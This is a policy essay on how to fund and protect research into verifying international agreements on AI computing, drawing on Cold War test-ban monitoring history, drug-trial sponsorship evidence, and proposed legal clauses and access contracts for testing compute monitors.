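ARPA also had some operational distractions. Sproull's predecessor left in early May 1963, about four months before Sproull took over, so the agency had no permanent director while the governments negotiated and signed the treaty. Sproull found that the biggest problem of his tenure was Project Agile, which developed equipment and methods for the conflict in Vietnam.

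If the US government needed its generals to accept an agreement on AI compute, it would have a good reason to involve DARPA. It should also pay university researchers who can check DARPA's conclusions and contradict them in public.

### The arms-control agency and the nuclear laboratories

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was weak in a different way, because it needed the research but controlled little of it. By January 1963 its director, William Foster, was discussing monitoring stations with Soviet representatives, while ARPA was funding the research into how many stations would be enough.

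The agency's total research spending over its lifetime is unclear, but its share of two budgets from the 1990s was small. The Air Force's Phillips Laboratory then managed research contracts on test-ban monitoring for several departments. In fiscal 1995 the arms-control agency contributed $150,000 of the laboratory's $11.3 million budget, or 1.3%, according to the National Research Council. The Department of Energy contributed $3.67 million. In fiscal 1996 the arms-control agency contributed another $150,000 to a budget of $9.74 million.

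The agency used some of its money well. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* describes a small programme, first at the agency and later at the State Department, that helped to move research into operational use. But a body that provides 1% of the funding can't expect to decide what researchers study. An arms-control agency may also accept a monitor too easily, because its staff want the agreement that the monitor would make possible.

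According to the same account, the Pentagon transferred seismic research to the Department of Energy in 1994 but continued to pay for some of it. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, and in fiscal 1997 it had $69.6 million for research on monitoring a complete test ban, which four laboratories shared. Satellite systems got the largest part, $45.1 million. Seismic methods got $11.6 million, and on-site inspection got $0.2 million.

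The National Research Council's figures also show that the Department of Energy gave researchers outside the laboratories about $4.4 million in fiscal 1996, and that this funding then almost disappeared. The Pentagon set aside $8.8 million for outside research in 1997, whereas universities and some contractors had relied mainly on a total of about $12 million a year. Outside researchers therefore lost money soon after the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when there was more to monitor than before. Ring-fencing a laboratory's whole budget would not have prevented this, which is a good argument for reserving a minimum share for outsiders.

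Universities had a similar experience with ARPA, which had turned increasingly from basic research to building systems. In 1990 Congress used some of ARPA's money to set up a university programme under the Air Force. Other scientists judged each proposal's quality, while ARPA and the Air Force centre that would use the results judged its relevance. That is a sensible way to choose grants, and the programme made 57 awards. However, its funding was unstable, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

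The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy since 2000, offers a steadier arrangement. Its nonproliferation research office has its own budget, separate from the programmes that secure nuclear material in the field, and funds university consortia. In 2014 and again in 2019, the NNSA chose the University of Michigan to lead a consortium on verification, each time with $25 million over five years. Five years is long enough to train a doctoral student, and spending $5 million a year leaves most of the office's budget for laboratories and contractors.

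A university can also be the main home for this kind of work. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding* reports a five-year contract that could be worth up to $46.7 million. That averages at most $9.3 million a year, and the actual amount could be much lower. The university has a centre for research on detecting nuclear explosions and verifying treaties, and a Pentagon office for threat reduction and arms control manages the contract. The researchers therefore work for a university and have a customer who knows about treaties, but the Pentagon still controls the money.

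### Proposals for AI compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed the most detailed institutional plan, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI industry would together lead an AI Verification Consortium. IFP argues that no organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready in case governments need it soon. The consortium would set targets and deadlines, award grants, run prizes and give diplomats information for talks with other countries. It would also coordinate test hardware and the building of a pilot data centre whose work others could verify.

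Companies would bring knowledge that the government lacks, and they could check that a monitor fits the equipment in real data centres. But they would also help choose the methods used to check them.

ARPA had a version of this problem. For its first two years it depended on technical specialists from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that had recruited most of them on leave from industry. They knew the subject and got the agency working quickly. They also invited proposals from outsiders, evaluated them and helped manage the resulting projects, and some tried to set things up to benefit themselves after they left. In 1960 ARPA began putting its own employees in charge. The first civil servant to run its missile-defence programme later recalled handing out project files to new staff with no feel for what was in them.

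The consortium could probably avoid both problems if company engineers gave advice and lent equipment while government engineers made the awards. CAISI would need a separate budget for the government engineers and would need to hire them before the consortium started spending much money. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its activities, which would reduce the temptation to move these engineers to model testing but wouldn't prevent it.

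IFP also recommends separate programmes at DARPA and the NSF. DARPA would build complete prototypes that AI companies could use to prove claims about their compute without revealing trade secrets. The NSF would fund the underlying science, possibly through X-Labs, an initiative for organisations that work on technical problems too difficult for ordinary university and company laboratories. IFP's precedent for the DARPA programme is Vela, which it describes as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. But Vela started four years before the treaty, which makes it a better precedent for research on AI compute than IFP suggests.

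Three programmes are a lot for a field with perhaps fifteen full-time engineers, and they could end up competing for the same people. IFP replies that the work is urgent enough to justify trying several approaches at once, and that DARPA and the NSF can reach experts whom the consortium might miss. This is reasonable if the NSF goes first and uses its grants to bring in people from neighbouring subjects. Large DARPA contracts would make more sense a year or two later, when there are more engineers to hire.

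In Britain, Milton wants a team inside AISI modelled on its existing red team and alignment team. It would do research, award grants and act as the contact for international discussions. AISI has the AI knowledge, and the National Cyber Security Centre could supply expertise in attacks by hostile states. Milton also argues that ministers would make better decisions in a negotiation if some of their own officials understood the technology well. This argument is strong even though his company could benefit from the proposal.

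AISI could probably start the programme faster than any other British body, but it would be an awkward permanent host. It can test unreleased models because developers trust it with them, so it might hesitate to publish a flaw that embarrassed one of those developers, such as a way to defeat the monitoring in the developer's data centres. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if a team there built its own monitor while deciding which other designs received grants.

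The Lowy Institute article proposes an Australian programme in which the country's safeguards office and AI institute would set the scope together, and universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could take part. The safeguards office would bring experience of treaties, and the AI institute would bring links with AI companies. One of them, or a third body, would still have to hold the budget and settle disagreements.

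The article also argues that Australia has no frontier AI developers, so it would have no domestic company to protect during an inspection and no advanced programme that could use another country's secrets. It acknowledges that China is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. Still, Australia hosts 21 facilities of the international network that monitors nuclear tests, the third most of any country, and has some standing as a place where others can collect data. It also has 160 data centres, and some of their operators could volunteer for power-monitoring trials.

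Verification could also be a designated project at a US national laboratory. Los Alamos's work on the Vela sensors shows how useful such a laboratory can be when a device has to survive where its owner can't visit. Its staff could also test a monitor by attacking it in secret before anyone relied on it. But Sproull was certain that the national laboratories had not wanted an underground test ban, and a laboratory with large AI projects of its own could likewise prefer rules that left those projects alone. The 1997 budget suggests that most of the money could also stay inside the laboratory. The project should therefore have an outside review panel and reserve a fixed share of its funding, perhaps a third, for researchers elsewhere.

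### Could donors run it without a government?

IFP accepts that its consortium could be purely philanthropic, and there is a good case for this. A foundation can make its first grant in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and no minister can stop it publishing. It can employ people of any nationality, and Chinese engineers might find it easier to work with a foundation than with DARPA. Donors have paid for much of the field so far, so they know many of the people in it.

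IFP gives three reasons for involving the US government anyway. The leading AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. The government can say which claims an international agreement would have to verify. Its participation from the start would also give people more confidence that the technology will work.

The first reason is the least certain, because some companies might lend hardware to a respected non-profit group without any pressure from Washington. The second is stronger, because a foundation could only guess at what negotiators need. Vela's seismologists knew that negotiators cared about earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, and they could work out how many remained unidentified. A foundation wouldn't know the equivalent number for AI training runs. A government could publish its requirements and leave donors to pay for the work, but officials who had never worked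 with the researchers might not know what to ask for.

The Joint Chiefs' role in 1963 supports the third reason. The people who had to be convinced were inside the government, and they listened to an agency they knew. IFP considers attacks by intelligence agencies a key part of testing its pilot data centre, and a philanthropic body would find these difficult to arrange. It would also have a conflict of interest if a donor's fortune came from an AI company.

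Donors would be most useful in the first year or two, while a government was still passing a law or setting up a fund. They could pay for a prototype costing about £1 million and insist that the designs and test results be public. After that, they could keep paying for a small group of independent critics, whose income would not depend on the programme they were criticising.

### Dividing the £40 million programme

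Britain could split the programme between ARIA and a research council to avoid relying on a single host. ARIA would be well suited to hold the Fund because it is used to risky research and doesn't test AI models for ministers. It could manage the testbed and the focused research organisation, at a cost of £18 million. A research council could award the £8 million of grants, with peer reviewers judging the quality of proposals and ARIA judging their relevance.

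The red team's £5 million should go to people who don't report to the manager of the focused research organisation, since they would be attacking that organisation's work. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre could help choose them. The Foreign Office would be the natural choice to lead the £5 million of joint experiments with other states, and it could tell researchers which claims it expected to negotiate about. The remaining £4 million would cover administration and the reserve.

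This arrangement would take longer to set up than a team at AISI, and four organisations would have to cooperate. AISI could lend two or three people to plan the programme in the meantime, as long as the government set a date for handing the work over. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders would depend on the Fund's own reports to learn how it spent the money. The law would have to apply the reporting duties in the model clauses to ARIA and every organisation it funded.

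## Protecting the findings from those who pay

The model clauses would keep the £40 million in the Fund, but they would not stop a minister from influencing what the researchers report. Most ways of doing that don't involve moving money.

A funder can influence the findings through its choice of question. A ministry that wants an agreement can ask whether a power meter detects ordinary training, which it does well, and leave out training that the operator has disguised. One that opposes an agreement can ask whether the meter catches every disguised run, which it will not. The funder can also pick researchers whose views it already knows, or decide which chips and data they may use. Once they have a result, it can classify it, delay the paper until after a summit, or write a summary that is more optimistic than the data justify. If a team has embarrassed the ministry, the ministry may refuse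 to renew its grant and cite changed priorities. The funder can influence findings without giving an improper order, because researchers with salaries to pay can usually guess what it would like to hear.

Several of these things happened in a dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, which ran from 1976 to 1990.

### A formula from Nevada

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to yields of 150 kilotons of TNT. Both governments said they had kept to the limit since 31 March 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

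American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from its P waves, the compression waves that usually reach a recording station first. They measured the waves at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size.

Those earlier explosions were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so the waves lose much less energy passing through it. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. To correct for this, seismologists subtract a number called the magnitude bias from the Soviet reading before they apply the Nevada formula.

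The US government had an early warning of the problem. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

For large explosions, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula that, with the bias written in, becomes

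log₁₀(Y) = 1.25 × (m − b) − 4.95

where Y is the yield in kilotons, m is the measured magnitude and b is the bias. The largest tests at Semipalatinsk under the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.2. With no correction, the right-hand side is 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10^2.80 is about 631 kilotons.

| Bias subtracted | Magnitude used | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
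| 0 | 6.20 | 631 | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 | 2.4 |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 | 1.2 |

Each 0.1 increase in the assumed bias cuts the estimate by a quarter, so the choice between 0.2 and 0.45 decided whether the Soviet Union seemed to be testing at more than twice the limit or only slightly above it.

The remaining excess in the last row may not be real. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests and expected small errors in the formula, or local differences in the rock, to explain the excess. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used other magnitude readings, another calibration and a bias of 0.35, and got an average of 153 kilotons for the six largest tests, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). A bias value therefore means little without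 the formula used with it.

A power meter for AI chips could mislead a verifier in much the same way. Suppose engineers calibrate it on one kind of chip, but a rival state uses chips that draw more power for the same work. If the meter overstates computing by a factor of 1.78, the effect of a bias of 0.2, an honest run of 6 × 10^25 operations will appear to use 1.07 × 10^26 and so to break the rule.

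### Who argued for a correction

Researchers inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, and the department cleared their studies for publication. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government refused to accept the conclusions. Evernden had done some of that research himself.

After the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 and say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

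They complain that nobody gave a reason for the low figure, but van der Vink and Paine say the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That was a defensible aim for a military monitoring centre, but it increased the chance of a false accusation. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Supporters of the accusation saw any correction as a political favour to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the bias to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that within a year Soviet tests grew until they again appeared to be about twice the limit.

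Magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from at most 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. By the formula above, yields roughly tripled whatever the bias, because the same correction applies to every test at the site. But the starting yield depends on the bias. With a bias of 0.2, yields rose from 112 to 355 kilotons, as if the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty and then stopped. With a bias of 0.45, they rose from 55 to 173 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible explanation for the growth, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site.

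Outside the government, Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used surface waves, which travel near the top of the Earth and mostly bypass the hot rock. They chose explosions that had released little of the stress stored in the surrounding rock, since released stress can distort surface waves. They calculated the explosions' yields from these waves and used those yields to recalibrate the P-wave formula for the whole site. Their results confirmed a large bias. Evernden and Marsh later used separate evidence, the travel times of P waves, and estimated the bias at Semipalatinsk to be 0.45.

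US intelligence on Soviet missiles also supported a larger correction. The CIA estimated from other evidence that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 put five Arctic tests of similar size before 1976 at 600 to 800 kilotons, although the Soviet Union had no known use for a warhead of that size. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons. This comparison assumes that Soviet engineers tested the warheads at full power. If they did, two parts of the US government were using incompatible estimates.

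According to Barth's history, American and Soviet scientists mostly disagreed along national lines in the late 1950s. In the 1980s the Americans disagreed with one another, and they didn't divide neatly into government and university camps. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, concluded in internal documents that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director told Congress the same in 1985. Lewis (2007) reports in *Seismology, Schmeizology* that the seismologists Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache argued in a scientific journal that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit. By 1988 Alewine ran nuclear monitoring at DARPA and Bache worked for a contractor.

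In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist who testified at five or more congressional hearings recalled strong resistance from conservative people at DARPA. But researchers at the agency also helped the critics' case by combining three kinds of seismic measurement to make yield estimates more precise.

### How officials responded

The government gradually gave way to its scientific panels, which repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and raised the figure several times during the decade. But officials continued to allege violations in public.

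Secrecy made official claims hard to contradict. The constants in the government's formula were classified. When Paul Richards of Columbia University testified to a House committee in 1986, the government removed words from his statement before releasing it. Evernden and Marsh had to guess at the missing words in a sentence that apparently said the government had accepted the scientific argument. Minutes of a Defense Intelligence Agency panel on the bias are now declassified but still have many gaps.

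Officials also restricted access to data and then complained that there wasn't enough of it. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk in Russia. The Soviet Union accepted, but the United States withdrew the offer because of export controls it imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve stations on Soviet territory, and the White House refused. The same year, a Defense Department official told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" for estimating Soviet yields. The department was also unwilling to rely on the private stations that American and Soviet scientists had begun to install around the Kazakh test site in 1986.

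Another problem was how officials described uncertainty. They told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If a cheat relied only on random error, the chance of two such tests both measuring that low was less than one in 1,600. The factor of two was also out of date. Combining Z independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of K, gives an overall factor of K^(1/√Z). For three methods with a factor of two each, this is about 1.5.

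The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the dispute for Congress. Its advisory panel included Bache and Sykes, who had argued opposite sides, as well as staff from three weapons laboratories and a former director of central intelligence. The office concluded in 1988 that the estimated Soviet yields were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. It added that the same method put about as many American tests as Soviet ones above that limit.

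Witnesses from the Reagan administration told a House committee that the report was flawed. The committee asked for technical evidence but received none. Its chairman then took the unprecedented step of criticising the witnesses in a foreword to the published hearing.

The administration wanted to measure yields with a cable buried close to each explosion. The method was reasonably accurate but required the testing state to cooperate in advance, so it could never detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on the cable would delay demands for a complete test ban. If he was right, the choice of research question served a policy, even if the engineers worked honestly.

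### How far the evidence settled it

A joint American and Soviet experiment in September 1988 allowed an independent check. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used the existing calibration to estimate the yield of a Soviet test at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and reported only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

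Lewis thinks this proved the critics right, and on the main question it did. Their calibration had passed a test they could not control, and it made Soviet tests at twice the limit look unlikely. But it could not rule out small violations, because the seismic estimate was uncertain by a factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, too uncertain to distinguish a test of 150 kilotons from one of 170. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

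It is less clear whether officials were dishonest. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that the accusations were known to be false from the start. The 1977 panel's unanimous caution suggests that they began more innocently. The failure to give the House committee any evidence in 1988 is much harder to excuse.

The fullest accounts come from people who took part. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the government for test data. Barth describes scientists of the period as "transnational arms control advocates" in the title of a 2006 article listed by IsisCB, a history of science bibliography. The participants' calculations are easier to trust than their account of their opponents' motives, because anyone can repeat the calculations.

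Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest. The institutions that judged whether the United States could verify further limits on testing were opposed to such limits. A defence ministry would have the same conflict if it wanted to use more AI compute than an agreement would allow and also ran the research on whether to trust that agreement.

### What drug trials show about sponsors

The best systematic evidence on how often funders affect results comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) compiles 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

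Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37; 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51; 29 papers). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The same calculation for favourable conclusions gives about 67. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first finding and low quality for the second.

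For harmful side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show a difference in either direction. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, overstated the evidence when it reported that sponsored studies also routinely show fewer harms.

The usual checks of research quality didn't explain the difference, which is the most useful result for a verification programme. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). TranspariMED says the reviewers named the framing of questions and selective reporting as common ways for sponsors to influence outcomes. A well-run experiment can therefore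 still mislead if the sponsor chose what to compare or how to word the conclusion.

Drug trials are only loosely comparable to AI verification research. Their sponsors were not assigned at random, and companies may simply pay for trials of the drugs they expect to work. A drug company nearly always wants its product to succeed, but the sponsors of verification research want different things. A firm selling a monitor would like it to pass, a developer facing inspection might prefer it to fail, and a ministry could want either, depending on its policy. There are also thousands of drug trials but perhaps a dozen verification projects, too few to measure a bias of 27%, so the safeguards have to work without anyone being able to tell whether they are needed.

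### Safeguards and how they fail

Arm's-length status means putting the programme in a body outside the ministry, so that ministers can't edit its reports or reassign its staff. This worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, which answered to Congress and could contradict the administration. But an arm's-length body still needs somebody to pay for it, and Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of wider budget cuts.

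The Haldane principle is Britain's traditional rule for protecting researchers from ministers. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a committee on the organisation of government in 1918. The modern version, in section 103 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, says that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The Act requires ministers to "have regard to" this principle when they fund or direct the research councils.

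A minister who has regard to a principle must consider it but can still decide against it. The principle covers individual proposals but not the choice of subjects, so a minister could properly tell a council to study power meters and ignore chip security. The statutory duty concerns only the research councils, so it doesn't protect grants from AISI, which is part of a government department.

ARIA has more freedom in law. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 gives ministers no general power to choose or stop the agency's projects, and doesn't let them dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act became law. Ministers still decide how much money it gets, appoint its chair, and may give it directions in the interests of national security. That last power is a narrow exception for most of ARIA's work, but a minister could apply it to almost any awkward result from research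 on checking a rival's data centres. A law creating the Fund should therefore require every such direction to be in writing and to expire, and should require the Fund to report that the direction exists.

Outside peer review is good at finding technical mistakes, but the drug evidence suggests it can miss a biased question. The 1977 panel shows that experts can also agree on a sound correction and then recommend only half of it. Review is also hard to arrange in a field with about fifteen full-time engineers, where most qualified reviewers will be rivals or former colleagues of the applicant. Reviewers from neighbouring subjects, such as chip security or nuclear safeguards, would help if they had enough time to learn the subject and permission to object to the question as well as the method.

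A fixed term protects a director from dismissal after an unwelcome report. A single six-year term would outlast most ministers' time in office. The weakness comes near the end, when the director is looking for another job and the most likely employers include AI companies. A ban on joining those companies for a year or two would help, but it would make the post less attractive to people who know the industry. Research teams have a similar problem when their grants run out. The ministry and the companies should have no vote on renewals, and a team that loses its grant should get enough money to finish and publish its work.

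Researchers also need a right to publish, but an unlimited right would be irresponsible because a paper might explain how to defeat a monitor already in use. A security review with no time limit would be worse, since officials could block a paper by never replying. The usual compromise is a review deadline, after which researchers may publish if officials have not replied.

A right to publish does little for researchers who can't get the data. In 1985, during the yield dispute, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it US policy to keep fundamental research as unrestricted as possible and to use classification where national security required control. University seismologists could publish their calculations freely, but the government's formula and much of the Soviet data remained secret. An official could therefore publicly cite a secret analysis that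 no outside researcher could check.

One remedy would be to require any official who relies on a secret finding in public to show the data to independent scientists with security clearance, who would publish their opinion of the claim. Someone other than the officials should appoint these scientists, because officials could otherwise choose friendly ones. Officials could still avoid the requirement by speaking vaguely.

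The last safeguard is to fund the red team separately from the team building the monitor. If the builders pay the people attacking their monitor, they can stop the attacks when money is short. In the £40 million programme, the red team's £5 million should go straight to a separate body, which would hire the attackers and publish their results. The attackers would still depend on the programme, since they would have nothing to attack if it closed. They might also report trivial flaws to look busy. Paying them for agreed amounts of testing, whatever they found, would reduce both incentives to misreport.

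### Model clauses on scientific independence

These continue the earlier clauses, and the time limits are again illustrative.

11. **Decisions.** The director chooses projects after outside review. No minister, official or donor may direct the choice of methods, the results or the wording of a report.

12. **Director.** The director serves one term of six years. A minister may remove the director only for misconduct or incapacity, and must publish the reasons.

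13. **Security review.** Researchers send a paper to the security reviewer 30 days before they publish it. The reviewer may object only to specific passages and must explain the harm they could do. If the reviewer doesn't reply in time, the researchers may publish.

14. **Delay.** An objection lasts 90 days. The reviewer may renew it once if independent scientists with clearance agree. After that, officials can withhold the passage only by classifying it, and the Fund reports each year how many passages they have classified.

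15. **Test results.** The Fund announces whether a device passed or failed within 30 days of the end of a test, even if the details must stay secret.

16. **Public claims.** An official who relies publicly on a secret finding gives the data to cleared scientists within 60 days. The national academy of science appoints them, and they publish an opinion on whether the data support the claim.

17. **Renewal.** Ministries and companies have no vote on renewing a grant. A team that loses its grant receives six months' money to finish and publish.

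18. **Red team.** A separate body receives the red team's money directly from the Treasury. Its staff have the same right to publish as other researchers.

19. **Companies.** The Fund accepts no money from a company whose computing or products it may examine. It may accept free computing or equipment on published terms, if the company has no say over the research or its publication.

Clause 15 could cause trouble if a monitor failed while two states were relying on it, because both would learn from the announcement that cheating might work. Thirty days gives the inspectors some time to add another check. Ministers may reasonably want longer once monitors for AI compute are in service, but none are yet.

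### Company money and company help in Britain

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Microsoft also contributes. This is a moderate conflict of interest for research on how AI models behave. Both companies would benefit from good results, and a shared fund is better than separate contracts because donors find it harder to steer. The main risk is in the choice of questions, since a company may prefer work that improves its existing models to work that casts doubt on building them.

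The conflict would be much more serious in verification research, where researchers might have to report that one of the donors could cheat. Clause 19 would exclude the donors' money. The government could afford this, since the Alignment Project would still have more than £21 million without OpenAI's contribution. If the government wanted the industry to pay, it could charge every large developer a fee set by law, which no company could withdraw after a bad report.

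Nvidia has pledged $250 million in computing for UK safety research. At $1.34 to the pound, that is about £187 million, more than four times the cost of the whole illustrative programme, although the figure depends on how Nvidia prices its own contribution. Many researchers would be foolish to refuse the computing. They could use it to run large simulations, or to test whether a model gives exactly the same output when someone re-runs it.

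Access provided by Nvidia would be a bad basis for research on whether the company's security features can resist attack. Researchers might avoid the subject to keep their access, even if Nvidia never complained. That work should use the testbed's own chips, which researchers could also open and damage.

AISI has a different conflict of interest because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A developer that disliked a report could legally refuse AISI access to its next model. But developers also have reasons to cooperate, since a good result from AISI is useful to them and a company that refused would have to explain why it no longer wanted independent tests. A legal duty to provide access would remove most of the pressure on AISI. Without one, AISI staff could advise the Fund on AI models but should not decide whether the Fund publishes a flaw in a developer's data centre.

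Firms that advise the government on verification may also want to sell it equipment. Amodo, for example, hosted the H200 power experiments and would benefit if AISI reviewed its pilot, as Milton recommends, though his advice may still be right. The Institute for Progress's proposed consortium would have the same problem on a larger scale, because AI companies would help to lead it.

A government that ignored everyone with a commercial interest would lose a large share of the expertise in such a small field. The government can take advice from firms as long as it publishes that advice, so that competitors and critics can respond. A firm that helps write the test for a contract should not be allowed to bid for it. The Procurement Act 2023 already requires a public body to exclude a supplier if a conflict of interest gives the supplier an unfair advantage that the body can't remove. The Act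 covers purchases but not ordinary research grants, so the Fund would need to extend the same rule to grants.

Reviewing Amodo's pilot could still be a good first job for a British team. Someone other than Amodo should choose the reviewers, and Amodo should agree in advance to let them publish whatever they find.

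## Giving outside researchers access to chips, data centres and secrets

A research team with protected funding and a right to publish can still fail if it has no access to the equipment. A realistic test of a monitor for AI compute needs current chips, a working data centre and some knowledge of companies' confidential designs. Whoever supplies these can also withdraw them, perhaps just after the team has found something that embarrasses the supplier. A cloud provider can close an account, a chip maker can stop sending technical documents, and a data centre operator can end a visit.

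IFP considers access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck for prototypes. Researchers can reduce the problem by using the cheapest arrangement that lets them answer their question, and agreeing in advance what the supplier may stop.

### Five kinds of access

Renting cloud machines is the cheapest way to start. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, eight chips for 1,000 hours cost $24,000, or about £18,000. That is enough computing time to work on exact re-running, or to write programs that disguise training as inference. Researchers can also study the signed statements a chip issues about its software, but they can't open or alter the machines, measure their power use or see what else is in the building. The provider controls access, and its security staff could easily mistake a red team for real attackers.

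A publicly owned testbed, such as the £10 million one in the illustrative programme, lets researchers open and break the equipment. The Fund decides who uses it, though chip makers still control the firmware updates and confidential documents. IFP wants companies to supply hardware for such testbeds. This raises the conflict of interest discussed earlier, and the companies would also need to give up ownership of the hardware, because few researchers will run destructive tests on borrowed equipment.

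IFP also proposes a contest suited to a testbed. Each team, which could be a national AI institute or a company, would get a cluster drawing less than about a megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. The teams would run real AI work under mock agreements with one another and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The illustrative testbed has two racks, so two teams could run a small version of the contest, but two racks are too few to show how well monitoring would work with thousands of chips and hundreds of unrelated users.

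The programme could borrow time on a national research computer to meter many chips at once and find out how often honest scientific work sets off the alarm. Milton suggests Isambard, part of Britain's national AI computing capacity. Researchers couldn't risk damaging the machine, and every hour they booked would delay somebody else's research. The operator would control access, and the computer's other users would have to agree to the monitoring.

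Milton also proposes experiments in the data centres of Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government chose for AI infrastructure. Testing a device in a monitored section of a commercial site would show whether it survives ordinary maintenance. At the failure rate cited earlier, a hall with 2,000 chips would have about one unexpected hardware fault a day, and a technician might have to break a seal to fix it. Researchers couldn't freely attack machines that serve paying customers, or read those customers' data. The operator could withdraw at any time unless the contract prevented it. The government could make hosting such tests a condition of its help with a Growth Zone site, which would give the operator a reason to stay.

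The most expensive arrangement is a data centre designed for verification from the start. IFP wants a pilot because parts that work separately may not work together at an acceptable cost, and it expects engineers to need several attempts. Buying 1,000 H100s would use more than half of the £40 million programme, not counting the building, so the data centre would need separate funding. IFP's proposed consortium would presumably control access, which would give the AI companies partial control.

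RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a related design that engineers could build with proven technology. It protects AI models from the most capable foreign spies by dividing the system into separate parts, fixing the software, limiting who may enter, and using data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Some of this would help a verifier, since a building with few exits for data needs fewer network taps and fixed software is easier to re-run. But, like Britain's programme on secure AI computing, RAND's design protects the owner from outsiders, including inspectors. It also covers only inference, so a pilot built this way would teach researchers little about monitoring a permitted training run.

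The contract terms below are proposals, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Tampering | Damage | Intellectual property | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired cloud machines | Provider permits listed software attacks on the machines the team has rented | Team's liability has a fixed limit | Provider gets no rights over the team's code or results | No approval needed, but the provider gets 30 days' private notice of a security flaw |
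| Public testbed | Anything, including opening chips | Fund accepts total loss | Chip makers list the documents they want kept secret | Free after the Fund's own security review |
| National research computer | Meters and taps on agreed racks at booked times | Fund pays for repairs and lost time, up to a limit | Users keep their code and data, and researchers record only agreed signals | Operator may correct facts but not conclusions |
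| Section of a commercial data centre | Sensors and seals on live machines, attacks only on isolated ones | Insurance covers the operator and its customers | Operator lists its secrets before work starts | Operator has 30 days to object that a passage reveals a listed secret, and an independent arbiter decides |
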